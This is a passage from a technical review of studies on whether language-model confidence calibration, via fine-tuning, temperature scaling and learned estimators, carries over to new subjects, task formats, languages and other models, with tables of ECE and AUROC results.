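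Temperature scaling did little on HellaSwag because the temperatures were tuned on SWAG, where the models were already calibrated. The best temperatures for the two models were 0.99 and 1.10 on SWAG, but 3.61 and 2.77 on HellaSwag. Label smoothing worked much better on HellaSwag, but it raised RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088 because it lowers confidence everywhere, which helps only where confidence is too high.

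The most informative recent test of SFT on new subjects comes from Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to write a numerical confidence with its answer. To get the targets, they sampled each training question ten times, measured how many answers agreed, and looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. They trained on a combination of MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions), GSM8K and TriviaQA, then tested on new questions from those sets and on three new ones. MetaMedQA covers medicine and LegalBench covers legal reasoning:

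| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On the training subjects, the average ECE fell from 0.59 to 0.06. On the new ones it fell only from 0.22 to 0.19, and on TruthfulQA it rose. Ranking improved on all three new tests, though by less than on the training subjects. A lawyer or doctor could use the fine-tuned model's confidence to decide which answers to check first, but couldn't assume that an answer given with 0.8 confidence has an 80% chance of being correct.

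A base-rate shift may explain part of this. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K got at most a quarter of the questions right, while its low starting ECE on TruthfulQA suggests that its usual high confidence was nearly justified there. Training on hard questions would then have taught it to be too cautious on easier ones. But TruthfulQA also tests common misconceptions, which a model may repeat consistently, making it overconfident instead. The ECE doesn't show which effect was larger.

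The way the targets were built creates a similar risk. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state the level of agreement directly, the ECE on the training subjects stayed between 0.23 and 0.40. About half of the improvement in calibration therefore came from converting agreement into accuracy, and a conversion measured on trivia and school mathematics may not hold for legal questions.

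*CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. This also improved their calibration on trivia and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but the paper still describes calibration outside the training distribution as challenging.

### New tasks and formats

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested a base-rate shift with real data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, holding the answers fixed and training only the confidence. They trained one version to write a percentage, using the model's accuracy on that type of problem as the target, and another to predict "True" or "False" with cross-entropy, which is close to the self-evaluation training of Xie and colleagues.

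They then tested both on two new sets. Multi-answer contains problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and is much easier: median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% in training. Multiply-divide is somewhat harder than the training set. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using bins with equal numbers of answers:

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
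|---|---|---|
| Written percentage, fine-tuned | 0.164 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.384 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.094 |
| One fixed number from the training set | 0.311 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, the "True" probability was far too low, as the base-rate argument predicts, and its calibration was worse than that of a single fixed number. It was well calibrated on Multiply-divide, but the fixed number did nearly as well, because the base rate had changed little and almost any method that matched it would have scored well. The fine-tuned probability had a better Brier score there than the fixed number (0.117 against 0.153), so it also carried some information about individual answers. The answer probability without any fine-tuning scored better than both, at 0.104.

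The written percentage was better calibrated on the easier problems, although it too was underconfident. Lin and colleagues suspect that the "True" version overfitted, partly because they could use early stopping only for the written percentages.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it knows the answer, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained the model with cross-entropy on whether each answer was right. P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other tasks it was often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low.

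On arithmetic, ranking transferred without calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model's AUROC was 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5. Training on all four tasks lowered the score to 0.108.

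More varied training didn't reliably calibrate the model on GSM8K, which was in neither training set. The AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant document, even though training included none. The model gave an 18% probability that it knew which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the probability rose to 78%.

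In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) got better transfer from a broader training set. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to judge whether proposed answers were right, using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks. This data contained almost no social science, but the confidence estimates were about as good on social science questions as on other subjects. Models trained on multiple-choice questions also did almost as well on open-ended questions as models trained on open-ended ones, and transfer in the other direction was easier. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions failed when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the frozen model. The fine-tuned models also gave answers to unanswerable questions lower confidence than models that were only prompted did.

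Kapoor and colleagues got this result by training with cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels and a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original's. Without the penalty, the average ECE was 0.299 instead of 0.108, though the AUROC barely changed. They also applied temperature scaling before computing the ECE in their main comparison, so those figures reflect both fine-tuning and temperature scaling.

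Changing the form of the confidence judgement can stop transfer completely. Steyvers and colleagues trained some models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This didn't improve the confidence they stated for single answers, and training on single answers didn't improve the comparisons. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks lowered its ECE to 0.15 on both medicine and law, but its ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.13, above the 0.10 it started with. Joint training also improved Llama 3.1 70B's confidence judgements for single answers, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

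### New languages

There is less evidence about changes of language. In the multilingual experiments described earlier, SFT on general instructions usually raised the ECE on translated questions, but that training didn't teach the models to judge their answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a predictor that learns from whether a model's sampled answers agree. When the language of the mathematics problems changed between calibration and testing, the predictor had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. This is encouraging, but the test covered only mathematics, and a new language may matter more when facts are harder to recall in it.

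### Answers from a different model

A confidence estimator might learn something about its own model's knowledge, or it might only learn which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data. They fine-tuned each model to predict which trivia questions A could answer, and did the same for B. When predicting A's knowledge, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. When predicting B's knowledge, B had an AUROC of 0.872 and A had 0.846. So most of what the P(IK) estimators had learned applied to both models.

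Kapoor and colleagues found even less sign of self-knowledge. Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. To see how much depended on the question alone, they kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones. The resulting model still did surprisingly well, though much worse than one trained on the real answers. Their estimators therefore learned both which topics cause errors and how to assess an answer. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) similarly found that training a model on data made from another model's answers gave calibration close to what it got from data made from its own answers.

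These results make it practical to use one model as a judge for several others, but AUROC doesn't reflect a change in the base rate. A judge trained on a weak model's answers may rank a stronger model's answers well and still give them far too little confidence, as in the example with 0.5 and 0.9. An estimator that relies on a model's internal state can also fail if that state changes too much. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence model alongside the main one and found that it generally transferred to versions of the main model trained in other ways. It transferred less well to a version that had learned to reason about its own confidence, which the paper attributes to a larger change in internal representations.

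### Fine-tuning or a correction afterwards

A correction such as temperature scaling has only one or two adjustable numbers, so it can't memorise its training data. But those numbers may be wrong for new data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* measured this on the same four preference-tuned models that Xiao and colleagues used. It tested them on multiple-choice questions after fitting a temperature either to similar questions or to a different domain. It also fine-tuned them with the method of Xiao and colleagues, on similar questions or on Alpaca's general instructions. The table gives the ECE:

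| Model | Before | Temperature, similar data | Temperature, different data | Fine-tuning, similar data | Fine-tuning, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.171 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.239 | 0.175 |
| Olmo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.237 | 0.181 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.245 | 0.204 |

Fitting a temperature to different data made two of the four models less well calibrated than they were without correction. Fine-tuning on different data also made calibration worse in two models. Xiao and colleagues had found that each method worked better than the other on two models under the milder shift to ARC-Challenge.

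The poor results for fine-tuning on similar data are harder to explain, because Xiao and colleagues reported ECEs between 0.024 and 0.065 under nearly the same conditions. In the later study, accuracy rose by 5 to 12 percentage points instead of about 2, so training may have gone further and pushed the models towards certainty. Differences in implementation could also be responsible. Either way, a developer can't assume this kind of fine-tuning will calibrate a model, even on questions similar to its training data.

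*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* introduces a method that encourages the model, during training, to spread out its probabilities on held-out questions. On different data, models trained this way had an ECE between 0.038 and 0.105. Like label smoothing on HellaSwag, the method works without knowledge of the new domain because the models were already overconfident. It could make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

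The study also fine-tuned the models on one set of open questions (PopQA) and tested semantic calibration on another (TriviaQA). The average error rose from 0.085 to 0.111 with the method of Xiao and colleagues, even with its best settings, and fell to 0.067 with the new method. The format stayed the same, so a change in the questions alone was enough to undo any benefit from Xiao and colleagues' method.

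Corrections can also transfer in only one direction between two datasets. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections on GSM8K and on GSMHard, a more difficult version. The GSM8K corrections improved calibration on GSMHard, but the GSMHard corrections generally made it worse on GSM8K. Differences in difficulty could produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. The correction fitted on easy problems lowers 0.99 to 0.9, which reduces the calibration error on hard problems from 0.39 to 0.30. The correction fitted on hard problems lowers it to 0.6, which increases the error on easy problems from 0.09 to 0.30.

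Training a confidence estimator on richer information seems to help. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrated token probabilities did well on familiar data but were worse than the raw ones when moved between mathematics datasets. The learned predictor had the lowest average error of the methods that need only one answer per question. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* found that its confidence model's advantage over calibration applied after training grew when the model moved from mathematics to factual questions. These estimators learn to judge answers, whereas ordinary SFT trains a model on the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of SFT examples can harm calibration on new tests as well as familiar ones.

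Another option is to keep adapting the model as the questions change. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) does this without needing the correct answers. It trains the model to state a confidence closer to the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The method updates the model only when the incoming questions shift, which meant training on 6% to 26% of them. This lowered the ECE by 56% to 78% across four small models and four subjects. However, the method depends on the "True" probability being better calibrated than the stated confidence, and in Lin and colleagues' test with easier problems, the fine-tuned "True" probability was the less well calibrated of the two.
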